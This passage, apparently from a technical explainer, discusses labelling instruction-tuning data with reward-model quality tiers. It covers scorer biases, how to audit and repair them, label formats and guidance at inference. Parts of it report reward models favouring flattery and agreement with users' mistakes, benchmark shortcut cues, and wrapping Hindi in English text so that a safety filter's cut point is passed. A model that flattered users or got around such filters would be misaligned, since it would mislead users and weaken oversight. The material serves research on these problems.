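If the scorer treats length the same way for every prompt, the last fraction is 0.6/0.133, or 4.5, and the label multiplies the odds of a long answer by 4.5. For a typical prompt, the chance of a long answer rises from 25% to 60%. For a simple factual question that gets a long answer 5% of the time in the data, it rises to 19%.

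Some of this shift may be justified, because long answers can be better. Suppose careful human raters would have put 100 long answers in the top tier instead of 150. Then the rise from 25% to 40% reflects quality, and the rise from 40% to 60% is the scorer's bias. The training data contain only the label, so the model learns both parts without distinguishing them. The same happens with every other feature the scorer overrates. Asking the model for top-tier answers therefore also means asking for longer, more confident or more heavily formatted ones, depending on the scorer.

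### Length, formatting and flattery

Length is the best-known of these biases. Prasann Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that longer responses tend to win in preference data, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. But we can't tell from a correlation between length and score whether length itself raises the score, because thorough answers are also longer.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of a response at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting applied to both. Three people judged each pair.

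The models tested preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the padded version 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists was mostly not an error, because people liked the lists too. The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. A typical vague answer about exercise claims benefits for weight, health and well-being without explaining any of them. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at 0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's preferences.

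Because all four reward models had learned from the same preference data, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the source of the bias. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response used a list, that response won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. That imbalance is slight, yet jargon was among the features where the reward models differed most from people.

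Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a padded correct one of about 480. An older model did no better than chance at choosing the normal-length correct answer over the incorrect one, but often chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. With such a scorer, the top label would favour shorter answers, sometimes over correct ones.

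The evidence on flattery depends on how flattery is defined. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added praise and agreement to a response, reward models favoured the flattering version slightly less often than people did. Prompted language models, which developers use to score by rubric, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Fein and colleagues had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right. The five reward models favoured agreement with the user's mistake in 24% to 63% of cases. If a dataset has many mistaken users, its top tier would include some wrong answers that agree with them.

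Fein and colleagues found two further biases that matter for labelling. Adding a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, so a top label may make a model sound more certain than it should. The scores also depended on how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Many instruction-tuning sets combine responses from several models, so their tiers will partly reflect which model wrote each response.

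### Dialect and language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software rules to convert 1,843 test examples from mainstream American English into African American Language. Seventeen reward models identified the better response less often after the conversion, by 4 percentage points on average, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. All 17 also gave the converted responses lower scores. The models also scored 2,365 texts that people had written in African American Language, mostly tweets, and a human translation of each. Nine models scored the originals higher, six scored the translations higher and two showed no clear difference. Unnatural conversions may therefore explain part of the results on the converted examples, although the tweets were also unlike the text that reward models usually score.

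All 17 reward models tested gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American Language. If the training data included replies in African American Language, a top label based on these scores would steer the instruction-tuned model away from replying in the user's dialect.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer identical. Eight of ten reward models scored the two versions significantly differently, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while planning problems scored higher in African American English. A developer therefore can't correct for dialect with one adjustment and has to test the scorer on the tasks in the dataset.

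The differences between languages are larger. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, scored the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic got some of the highest average scores, while English, French, Italian and Spanish got some of the lowest. For four reward models, scores tended to rise as a language's share of web text fell, with a rank correlation of −0.81. This may be because scorers give higher scores to text that is hard for them to predict, but scores still differed by language after Zhou and colleagues accounted for this.

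They then applied a single cut point at the median score to all languages, as a developer with two tiers might. On safety questions, one reward model scored 23% of English responses above the cut, compared with 67% of Ukrainian ones. One poor response, which accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech, scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian. A developer who ranked all languages together would train the model on many Ukrainian examples that had the top label but would have had the lower one in English.

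### What benchmark scores miss

That reward model still identified the better response in 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. Both responses in each pair were in the same language, so the shift between languages cancelled out and did not show in the accuracy figures.

Other benchmarks also miss some biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that five reward models, choosing between paired short scenarios, all favoured the longer text. Ten extra tokens multiplied a text's odds of being chosen by between two and four. Adjusting for length hardly changed the models' accuracy, because the correct and incorrect scenarios were almost equally long. Instruction-tuning sets are not balanced for length in this way, so the same preference could put many examples in the wrong tier.

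Surface features of a response can also indicate whether a benchmark counts it as correct. RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, has 1,865 cases, most with one preferred response and three rejected ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for such cues, found that apologetic refusals predicted the correct choice in the safety cases with 100% precision, and that Markdown headers helped predict it in the factual cases. A scorer that relied on these cues would do well on the test without judging the quality of the responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results in reinforcement learning.

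More recent tests check whether scorers favour style over human preference. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects real comparisons in which people rejected a response that was at least 30% longer than the other and had at least as much formatting. A scorer that does badly on these pairs is a poor choice for labelling, even if its overall accuracy is high.

### Auditing the tiers

A developer can check for these problems before training. The checks work best in a fixed order because each one leaves less to explain in the next.

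The easiest check is to tabulate every tier by length, format, task and language. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses features that a short script can count: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. In the example above, long answers might make up 60%, 22%, 12% and 6% of the four tiers from top to bottom. The table should also break these figures down by task. If long answers are common in the top tier only because essay questions score higher than sums, the problem is the comparison group.

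A table only identifies features to investigate. One of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave higher scores to longer responses across RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27, but gave lower scores to correct mathematics answers when they were padded. The longer responses were presumably better in other ways. To test whether a feature affects the score, the developer has to change only that feature, for example by removing headings or adding padding, and score the response again. Rewriting in both directions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, keeps the side effects of the rewrite out of the comparison. The most useful result is the share of examples that change tier, because the label changes only when the score crosses a cut point.

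This test requires the developer to know what to edit. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's choices, tests each reason by editing the responses, and keeps those that the results support. From 50 pairs, it identified six likely biases in one reward model, all more specific than "length" or "confidence".

Next, people rate a sample from each tier without seeing the label or the score. A hundred examples per tier give a standard error of at most 5 percentage points on the share that people consider good, which is enough to show whether the tiers differ clearly but not whether a small repair has helped. The developer can learn more by comparing people's ratings of long and short answers that have almost the same score, near the top cut point. If the scorer treated length correctly, people would rate the two groups equally. If they rate the short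 answers higher, long answers have been getting the top label too easily.

The last check is to score the dataset with a different scorer and compare the top tiers. The size of the overlap alone is not very informative, because two scorers that each correlate at 0.7 with quality and make independent errors would share only about 48% of their top quarters, while two with the same bias could share far more. The examples on which the scorers disagree are more useful. If the ones chosen by one scorer are mostly long or mostly in one language, the developer knows which scorer to examine. Reward models trained on the same data make a poor pair for this check.

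### Repairs and what they remove

One repair is to rank answers within narrower groups. In the example, the developer could rank the long and short answers separately and put the top quarter of each in the top tier. Long answers would then make up 25% of the top tier, the same as in the whole dataset. But human raters would have made them 40% of the tier, so the repair removes both the 20 points caused by bias and another 15 points that reflect a real difference in quality.

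The loss is smaller when the developer ranks within each language, because the prompt already shows which language it is in. But the developer must identify the language correctly. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, and a standard tool classified 44% of the mixed prompts as English. The lower English cut point then applied to them, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%. This was a deliberate attack on a safety filter, but instruction data can include mixed-language prompts by chance.

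Length is a feature of the response, and choosing the right length is part of answering well. Instead of forcing equal shares, a developer can subtract the part of the score that length predicts:

$$s_i' = s_i - b\,(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length and $b$ is the slope of a regression of score on length. If scores rise by 0.5 per 100 tokens and the average response has 200 tokens, the correction lowers the score of a 400-token response from 2.3 to 1.3.

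However, this slope includes the real advantage of thorough answers. The editing test gives a better slope. If 100 tokens of padding raise the score by only 0.2, the developer should subtract 0.4 from this response instead of 1.0. The difference matters most for newer scorers that already penalize padding. Their scores can still rise with length overall, so the ordinary regression would lower the scores of long answers further and make the existing bias worse.

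The correction can also work on average and fail on individual prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) retested a published method that fits a curve to length and score, then subtracts it from the score. With all prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between length and score across five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer reward models had a negative correlation after the correction, and for three of them it was stronger than the original correlation. This is a serious problem for labelling, which depends on differences among answers to similar prompts.

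Fein and colleagues make the correction inside the reward model. They average its internal state over padded answers and over concise ones, take the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove the component along that direction before the model computes its score. This reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, while accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same approach failed for agreement with users, because removing the agreement direction also made the reward models less likely to favour answers that agreed with users who were right.

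Retraining the scorer has similar side effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which a good response beats one with extra jargon, padding or another unwanted feature. The retrained reward models disagreed with people less often about jargon (by 17 percentage points) and vagueness (by 23), but more often about lists (17.3%, up from 12.6%) and flattery (44.4%, up from 40.6%). Before retraining, the models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so there was no excess preference to remove.

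Putting several scorers' scores on a common scale and averaging them reduces random error and any bias the scorers don't share. If two scorers each have a correlation of 0.7 with quality and make independent errors, their average has a correlation of 0.81, which raises the share of correct top-quarter labels from 60% to about 69%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share only reaches 64%. But if one scorer can evaluate a proof's reasoning and the other scores it by its layout, the average is less accurate than the first scorer alone.

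Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on length. Its responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but it expressed more confidence and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They also analysed 14,375 responses to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so favouring short answers in such data would also favour flattering ones.

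Labelling should be less prone to such extremes because its training responses are fixed in advance. But if a repair moves shorter, more confident answers into the top tier, the model will imitate them. After a repair, the developer should therefore redo the whole table, including the features the repair did not target, and later measure the same features in the model's answers under the top label.

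### Whether a visible label helps

Filtering passes on the same biases. If the developer in the example kept only the top quarter and trained without labels, the model would give long answers 60% of the time, and only more training could change that. With labels, the developer can ask the model the same questions with the top label, a lower label and no label, and compare the answers. If the top label makes answers too long for a particular use, the developer can stop using it there.

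Labelling makes the scorer's biases easier to inspect than filtering does, but the advantage is smaller than it seems, because a developer who filters can run the same audit by comparing the kept and discarded examples. Users learn little about these biases from the label itself, since someone who selects "high" has no reason to expect longer or more confident answers. If the top label is the default, most users will get its biases without seeing answers generated with another label.

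Switching the label off removes its benefits along with the scorer's biases. In the example, long answers would go back to 25%, although the human raters favoured 40%, and any real gains in accuracy that came with the label would be lost. A second label for length would give the developer finer control, because the model could then learn what a good short answer looks like from the 100 short top-tier answers. Extra labels only work for biases the audit has found, and each one divides the examples into smaller groups.

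## Writing the tier into the training example

Once an example has a tier, the developer has to add a label stating the tier to the text the model reads during training. The developer chooses what the label looks like, where it goes, whether the model is trained to predict it, and how many examples go without one. These choices affect how easily the model learns what a label means, and how it responds when a user supplies no label.

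### New tokens or ordinary words

A developer can add five tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for each tier. A new token takes up one position in the text, and no user will type it by accident. But the model represents each token by a list of learned numbers, which start out arbitrary for a new token, so nothing initially places tier 5 closer to tier 4 than to tier 1. Cui and colleagues instead use ordinary words such as "medium-high" and "high", which already have related meanings from earlier training and leave the vocabulary unchanged.

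Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, write the label in ordinary words and mark its beginning and end with new tokens. The markers separate the label from the user's text, where a word like "high" might be part of a question about blood pressure.

Li and colleagues trained one model with new tokens for five tiers and another with sentences describing the same tiers. On a programming test, 71.8% of programs were correct with tokens and 73.1% with sentences. The standard deviation across three training runs was about 1 percentage point, so this comparison shows little difference.

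### Where the label goes

The label can go in the system message, in the user's prompt or at the start of the response. The model processes text from left to right, so a label in any of these places can influence every token of the answer. A label ahead of the question can also change how the model processes it. In practice, the placement determines who controls the label, because the developer writes the system message, the user writes the prompt, and the model normally generates the response. Cui and colleagues use the system message during instruction tuning, while Luo and colleagues put the label ahead of the question.

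A label after the response can't steer it, but learning to predict that label teaches the model to grade the response it has just read. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested both positions in pretraining in *Beyond URLs*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages with quality scores, then tested them without giving a score. The average over nine benchmarks was 46.7 for ordinary training, 46.6 with a coarse score before each page and 47.1 with that score after it. A finer score, in tenths of a point, gave 47.3 before the page and 46.8 after it. These differences are small, and they reflect what the labels taught the model in general, not the effect of asking for the top tier.

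### Whether to train on the label

Developers normally mask a label in the system message or the prompt, but a label in the response counts towards the loss, which then has two parts:

$$-\log p(g \mid x) \; - \; \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, g, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The first part of the loss trains the model to predict the label $g$ from the prompt $x$, and the second is the ordinary loss for a labelled example. If the label is one token and the response has 200, the label contributes only about 0.5% of the terms, so training on it takes little away from training on the response. Learning to predict the label also lets the model handle a prompt that arrives without one. The model generates a likely label for that prompt, then continues as though someone had set it.

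Pretraining has no prompt to mask, and developers differ on whether to mask the label. Cui and colleagues train on the label in pretraining and mask it only in instruction tuning. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes starting each pretraining text with its type, language, domain and source. The developers trained on these descriptions for about 3.8 trillion tokens and then masked them. They hypothesized that the model had learned to use the descriptions by then, so all further training could go into predicting the text itself.

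### Leaving the label out of some examples

If every training example has a label, a prompt without one is unlike anything the model saw in training. Label dropout fixes this by omitting the label from a random share of examples. Fan and colleagues omit it from 10%. In a set of 100,000 examples with five equal tiers, that leaves 18,000 labelled examples in the top tier, while dropout of 50% would leave 10,000.

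A model that must write its own labels needs heavier label dropout in its training prompts. D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Treasure Hunt*, put labels in both the prompt and the response, so the model could learn just to copy them. When every training prompt had labels, the model correctly named the domain of an unlabelled prompt only 3.3% of the time. Removing the labels from half of the training prompts raised this to 74.9%, and removing them from 70% made almost no further difference.

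Developers should still test the model on unlabelled prompts of different lengths. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which trained models on text from artificial grammars, found that the effect of training with labels varied with prompt length.

### What labelled training aims at

Whatever the format, the target of training follows from a short calculation. For one prompt $x$, let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the training data, and $p(g \mid x, y)$ the chance that this answer gets label $g$. The probability of the answer and the label together can be written in two ways:

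$$p(y \mid x)\, p(g \mid x, y) = p(g \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, g)$$

Dividing by $p(g \mid x)$, the share of all answers to this prompt that get the label, gives

$$p(y \mid x, g) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(g \mid x, y)}{p(g \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the probability of an answer under a label is proportional to its probability in the data times its chance of getting that label. The training loss is lowest when the model gives each answer its probability under the label. Any mismatch raises the loss by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

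Suppose that the data contain three kinds of answer to a question about stale bread:

| Kind of answer | Probability in the data | Chance of the top label | Product | Probability with the top tier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-liner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Short explanation | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Explanation with advice | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The products add up to 0.26, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Setting the top tier triples the probability of the best kind of answer, but the middling kind is now the most likely because it was more common to begin with.

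Under this formula, the label can multiply an answer's probability by at most $1/p(g \mid x)$, or 3.8 here, because the answer's chance of being in tier $g$ can't exceed 1. If a fifth of the answers to a prompt are in the top tier, an answer that appears once in a thousand can rise to at most once in two hundred. An answer with zero probability in the data stays at zero, and if all answers to a prompt are in one tier, the label doesn't change their probabilities.

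A developer can give rare tiers more weight in training without changing the distribution of answers the model is trained to match for each label. For example, duplicating every top-tier example raises $p(g \mid x)$ for that tier but keeps the proportions among its answers the same, so the target for the top label doesn't change. The duplicates do change what the model learns to do without a label.

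The formula also shows why a model shouldn't infer its own quality label. If it picks labels as often as they occur in the data, averaging over the labels gives back $p(y \mid x)$, the same distribution as training without labels. If it always picks the most likely label, the result can be worse. For the bread question, 74% of answers miss the top tier, so the model would pick a lower label, and the probability of an explanation with advice would fall from 0.10 to 0.03. Inferring the label works better for properties such as language or domain, where the most likely value is usually the one the user wants.

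Luo and colleagues show that the same target solves a reinforcement-learning problem:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log p(g \mid x, y)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training. The first term rewards answers that are likely to get the label, and the second penalizes the model for moving away from the original distribution of answers. In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the weight of this penalty. Halving it squares the chances in the table and changes the three probabilities to 0.05, 0.41 and 0.54, which makes the best kind of answer the most likely. Labelling fixes the weight at 1, so to get the same effect the developer has to sample new answers with the label set to the top tier, score and label them, and train again.

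All of this describes the best possible result of training, which would require the model to predict exactly which answers deserve the top label before writing them. Real models can do this only roughly. *HelpSteer2* (2024) raises this problem with SteerLM, an earlier method that trains on labels for attributes such as helpfulness but doesn't ensure that the trained model's answers have the attributes a user asks for. To address this, SteerLM 2.0 samples several answers from the trained model, computes the right-hand side of the formula for each with a reward model, and trains the model to match those probabilities. This brings back much of the computation of reinforcement learning, since the model must generate new answers and a reward model must score them.

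### When each prompt has only one response

If each prompt has only one response, the training data never contains a high-tier and a low-tier answer to the same prompt. The model may then learn which prompts score well instead of which answers do.

The model learns to associate prompts with labels most directly when the label is part of the loss, because the loss then includes $p(g \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the prompt. Masking the label from the loss doesn't avoid the problem, because a label that is predictable from the prompt adds little information for the model to learn from. Ranking examples within each task helps, but the labels can still reflect differences in difficulty between questions in the same task.

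The more thorough solution is to collect several answers to each prompt. Luo and colleagues had their model write eight, dropped the prompts where all eight were right or all were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong answer for each of the others. Since every remaining prompt has one of each, the prompt doesn't predict whether an answer is right, and the model can use the feedback only by connecting it to the answer.

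Besides the extra work of generating and checking more answers, this has the drawback that the dropped prompts are mostly the easiest and hardest ones. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts succeed and the problem is dropped. At a success rate of 50%, the chance of eight identical outcomes is less than 1%.

### Labels that mean "at least this good"

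Li and colleagues object to ordinary tier labels because training gives every response in the top tier the same weight. If reward scores in the top tier run from 2.0 to 6.0 and average 2.9, the model learns to produce answers that average 2.9. They call this the bounded-learning effect. It also applies to filtering, which gives equal weight to every response above the cutoff.

Their alternative is a label that states a minimum. A response in the third of five tiers is an example of "at least tier 1", "at least tier 2" and "at least tier 3", so it appears in the training data three times, once with each label. They also replace the tokens with sentences. In the programming task, the label is a request for a correct Python solution with an efficiency score above a given number, and it states that scores run from 0 to 1.

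Finally, they drop every label whose threshold is below the median score, so that the model learns to go from good to better rather than from bad to average. With five equal tiers, only the thresholds at the 60th and 80th percentiles remain. Responses in the top fifth appear twice and those in the next fifth appear once. The bottom three fifths disappear, so the full method filters the data as well as labelling it.

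The programming test used Mercury, a benchmark of 1,889 Python tasks, each with solutions of varying speed. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on 20,000 task-solution pairs. The data average more than ten solutions per task, which makes them unusually well suited to labels. The efficiency score compares a program with reference solutions and is zero if the program fails. The last column of the table shows the average efficiency of the programs that worked, which is the efficiency score divided by the pass rate.

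| Training method | Pass rate | Efficiency score | Efficiency of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25% of solutions, no labels | 0.723 | 0.563 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary tiers, new tokens | 0.718 | 0.650 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary tiers, sentences | 0.731 | 0.662 | 0.91 |
| "At least" labels, new tokens | 0.764 | 0.676 | 0.88 |
| "At least" labels, sentences (full method) | 0.777 | 0.714 | 0.92 |

Working programs were faster with ordinary tier labels than with filtering, but the pass rate was no higher. The whole advantage came from easy tasks, where ordinary tiers had an efficiency score of 0.893 and filtering had 0.673. On medium and hard tasks the two were level. The full method beat filtering at every difficulty, and most of its advantage over ordinary tiers came from a higher pass rate.

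Repeating the best solutions could alone explain these gains, so Li and colleagues trained a model on the same repeated examples with the labels removed. It reached a pass rate of 0.727 and an efficiency score of 0.598, compared with 0.764 and 0.676 for the version with "at least" tokens. This is the study's clearest evidence that the labels themselves help.

The evidence for the "at least" meaning is weaker. When Li and colleagues kept the low thresholds, the version with tokens fell to 0.694 and 0.634, below ordinary tiers. They did not test ordinary tiers with the low ones removed, so the gain might come mostly from the removal. One possible reason is how often the model sees the label in training that it will be given at inference. The top label appears on only 7% of training examples with all five "at least" thresholds, 20% with ordinary tiers, and 33% with the low thresholds removed,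 and the results improve in the same order.

The exact wording made less difference. A shorter sentence that named the metric and the threshold without explaining the scale gave 0.772 and 0.703, close to the full method's results.

The full method also did best among the methods that train on fixed data in two other tasks, recommending products and avoiding toxic text. The training data for the toxicity task had one response for each of 85,000 prompts. Li and colleagues generated five responses to each test prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one over all prompts. The average was 0.139 for filtering, 0.134 for ordinary tiers and 0.115 for the full method. With a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary tiers did slightly worse than filtering on the programming test, with a pass rate of 0.629 compared with 0.635, while the full method reached 0.694.

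On the programming test, Li and colleagues also compared other ways of using the scores. Weighting each example by its reward gave a pass rate of 0.734 and an efficiency score of 0.602. Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions, did worse than filtering, at 0.675 and 0.498. Reinforcement learning with PPO reached 0.826 and 0.719, so the full method nearly matched its efficiency score but not its pass rate. Training took 24.5 hours with PPO, 12.4 with the full method and 11.6 with filtering. Quark, the earlier labelling method that repeatedly samples and scores new text, reached 0.813 and 0.730 in 20.8 hours. Li and colleagues caution that Mercury's deliberate spread of fast and slow solutions favours methods that use fixed data.

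Increasing the number of tiers generally helped until the top tier had too few examples. Replacing tiers with exact scores clearly hurt performance. Scores written to two decimal places gave a pass rate of 0.630 and an efficiency score of 0.506, compared with 0.731 and 0.662 for five tiers described in sentences. An exact score rarely repeats, so the model sees very few examples of each value. In pretraining, however, Fan and colleagues found that fine scores before the text worked better than coarse ones, but their model had 100 billion tokens to learn what each score meant. Instruction-tuning sets are much closer in size to the 20,000 examples of Li and colleagues.

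### Whether the top label teaches only the average

Li and colleagues give the bounded-learning argument a mathematical form:

$$|J - \bar{r}| \le (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) \sqrt{\varepsilon / 2}$$

Here $J$ is the average quality of the model's answers to the training prompts, $\bar{r}$ is the average quality of the examples with the label, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining KL divergence between the model and those examples. The more closely the model fits the examples, the closer $J$ comes to $\bar{r}$. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the two averages differ by at most 0.1.

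This follows from the Bayes formula. Under that formula, the target for the top label is the distribution of top-tier answers, in which an answer gets no extra weight for being better than the rest. But the "at least" label has the same target, because "in tier 5 of 5" and "at least tier 5" describe the same responses, which makes $p(g \mid x, y)$ the same for both. Renaming the label therefore can't raise the limit.

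Li and colleagues accept that their analysis also applies to "at least" labels, but their claim is about new prompts, where the inequality sets no limit. They argue that training on several thresholds teaches the model a general pattern of doing better, which it can extend beyond its examples. To support this, they asked the model for scores above any threshold used in training. Requests slightly above the highest threshold improved results a little, but performance declined as the requests rose towards 24% above it. The Bayes formula gives no prediction for these requests, because their labels never occurred in the data.

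The limit may not have mattered much in practice. One label sentence for the programming task specifies an efficiency score above 0.82. If this was one of the thresholds in training, the top tier must average more than 0.82, whereas the full method averaged 0.714 on the test tasks. The comparison is rough because the training and test tasks differ, but it suggests that the new labels brought the model closer to the top tier's average without exceeding it. The main obstacle was writing correct programs for unfamiliar tasks.

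### Written feedback as a label

A tier reduces the whole assessment of an answer to one word. Luo and colleagues point out that a correct but repetitive answer and a compact answer full of typos could both score 0.8. They use the written feedback itself as the label. The Bayes formula still holds with the comment in place of the tier. However, a comment may occur only once in the data, so the model has to use its knowledge of language to connect comments that mean nearly the same thing.

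Luo and colleagues tested this on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model without instruction tuning. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, compared each final answer with the known solution and wrote a short review of the response. At inference, they put a randomly chosen positive review before each question. The trained Qwen model averaged 28.8% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 27.0% before training and 30.4% for a model trained only on correct answers.

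One round of labelling was therefore less effective than filtering. Luo and colleagues then had the model answer new questions with a positive review in the prompt, collected reviews of those answers, trained on them and repeated the process. This raised the average to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from reinforcement learning with numerical scores from the same reviewer. The Bayes formula predicts a gain from repetition because each round again multiplies an answer's probability by its chance of a good review. But the repeated method also generates and scores new answers, as reinforcement learning does.

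The review in the prompt strongly affected the model's answers. The model solved 68.5% of the 500 problems in MATH500 with a positive review and 17.1% with a negative one. A review that mentioned unnecessary code led the model to include code in 74.3% of its responses, compared with 22.7% under the positive review. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, told to expect the same reviews, solved between 76% and 78% of the problems whichever review it got.

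However, most of the gap in accuracy came from the negative review, which lowered accuracy by more than 46 percentage points from the untrained model's 63.8%. The positive review raised it by less than 5. If reviews perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the Bayes target for a positive review would contain only right answers, and accuracy would be 100%. But a model has to be able to solve a problem to write the right answer that a positive label calls for, and it doesn't need that ability to write a wrong one.

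Reviews also carry unwanted requests. When the positive reviews praised conciseness, the model's responses got shorter each round and training became unstable. Removing comments about length from the requests prevented this. The quality of the feedback mattered less than one might expect. In a separate comparison, replacing the reviews with the kind of casual remarks a user might make lowered the average from 35.3% to 32.8%.

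*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, warns that models may learn to follow even incorrect critiques. Tier labels carry less of this risk because they contain no specific claims about an answer. Cui and colleagues train on critiques as well as tier labels, mostly outside instruction tuning.

### Feeding the label in through the model's parameters

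A label doesn't have to be text. Li and colleagues also tried converting each exact score directly into an input vector, but this gave a pass rate of only 0.614. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, had more success changing the model's weights. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with an adjustable level of caution, a number between 0 and 1 that sets what share of the worst responses training tries to improve.

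They compared writing this number in the prompt with using it to adjust either the final layer or the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. In the attention version, a small extra network turns the number into five weights. The model then adds five learned sets of adjustments to its attention parameters, each multiplied by one of the weights. This increased the number of parameters by about 1%. Both kinds of adjustment worked better than writing the number in the prompt, including at levels of caution the model had not seen in training.

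The result may not carry over to quality tiers. The main comparison used a model with only 70 million parameters, which may handle numbers in text poorly. A continuous setting is also harder to put into words than five tiers. Adjusting the model's parameters requires software that passes the setting to the model separately, whereas a written label works in any chat interface that lets the developer edit the system message.

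## Setting the tier at inference and testing its effect

After training, the developer chooses which label, if any, to add to a user's prompt. Developers usually add the top tier's label to every prompt. This works well only if the model has learned to associate that label with high-scoring responses to that kind of prompt, and if the reward model's scores measure the qualities that matter for the task.

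### Ways to set the tier

The simplest alternative is to leave the label out. If training included label dropout, the model then answers much as it would have after ordinary instruction tuning. A developer can also let the model infer the label, but when the label is a quality tier, this gives average answers at best.

The developer can also choose a label for each task by testing every label, and no label, on held-out prompts from that task and keeping whichever does best. This catches tasks where the top label lowers performance, but the system must recognise the task when a prompt arrives, and measuring the differences between five labels takes many held-out prompts.

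### Contrasting a high label with a low one

The last option uses two labels at once. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, compares a model's predictions under two conditions and exaggerates the difference. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. With tier labels, the score of each possible next token $y_t$ is

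$$\log p(y_t \mid x, \text{low}, y_{<t}) + \gamma \left[\log p(y_t \mid x, \text{high}, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, \text{low}, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. Software converts these scores back into probabilities and samples from them. A strength of 0 gives the low label's predictions and a strength of 1 gives the high label's. Larger values go past the high label.

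Suppose an answer so far reads "Bread goes stale faster in the fridge". Under the low label, the next token has a 0.2 probability of being "because" and a 0.4 probability of being a full stop. Under the high label, these two probabilities are swapped, and the other tokens still total 0.4. With a strength of 2, the probability of "because" rises to 0.62 and that of the full stop falls to 0.08.

Guidance takes two forward passes per token, one with each label, so the same compute could run a model twice the size without guidance. Sanchez and colleagues compared these two options on nine benchmarks, using ordinary prompts instead of quality labels. They found no significant difference on five benchmarks, while guidance did better on two and the larger model did better on the other two.

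Guidance can also use no label in place of the low label, provided that training included label dropout. At a strength of 2, it then weights each kind of answer by the square of its chance of getting the top label. In the earlier example about stale bread, this raises the probability of an explanation with advice from 0.31 to 0.54, as halving the KL penalty in reinforcement learning would, but without further training. Guidance also amplifies the scorer's biases. In the example where the top label raised the share of long answers from 25% to 60%, a strength of 2 would raise it to 87%.

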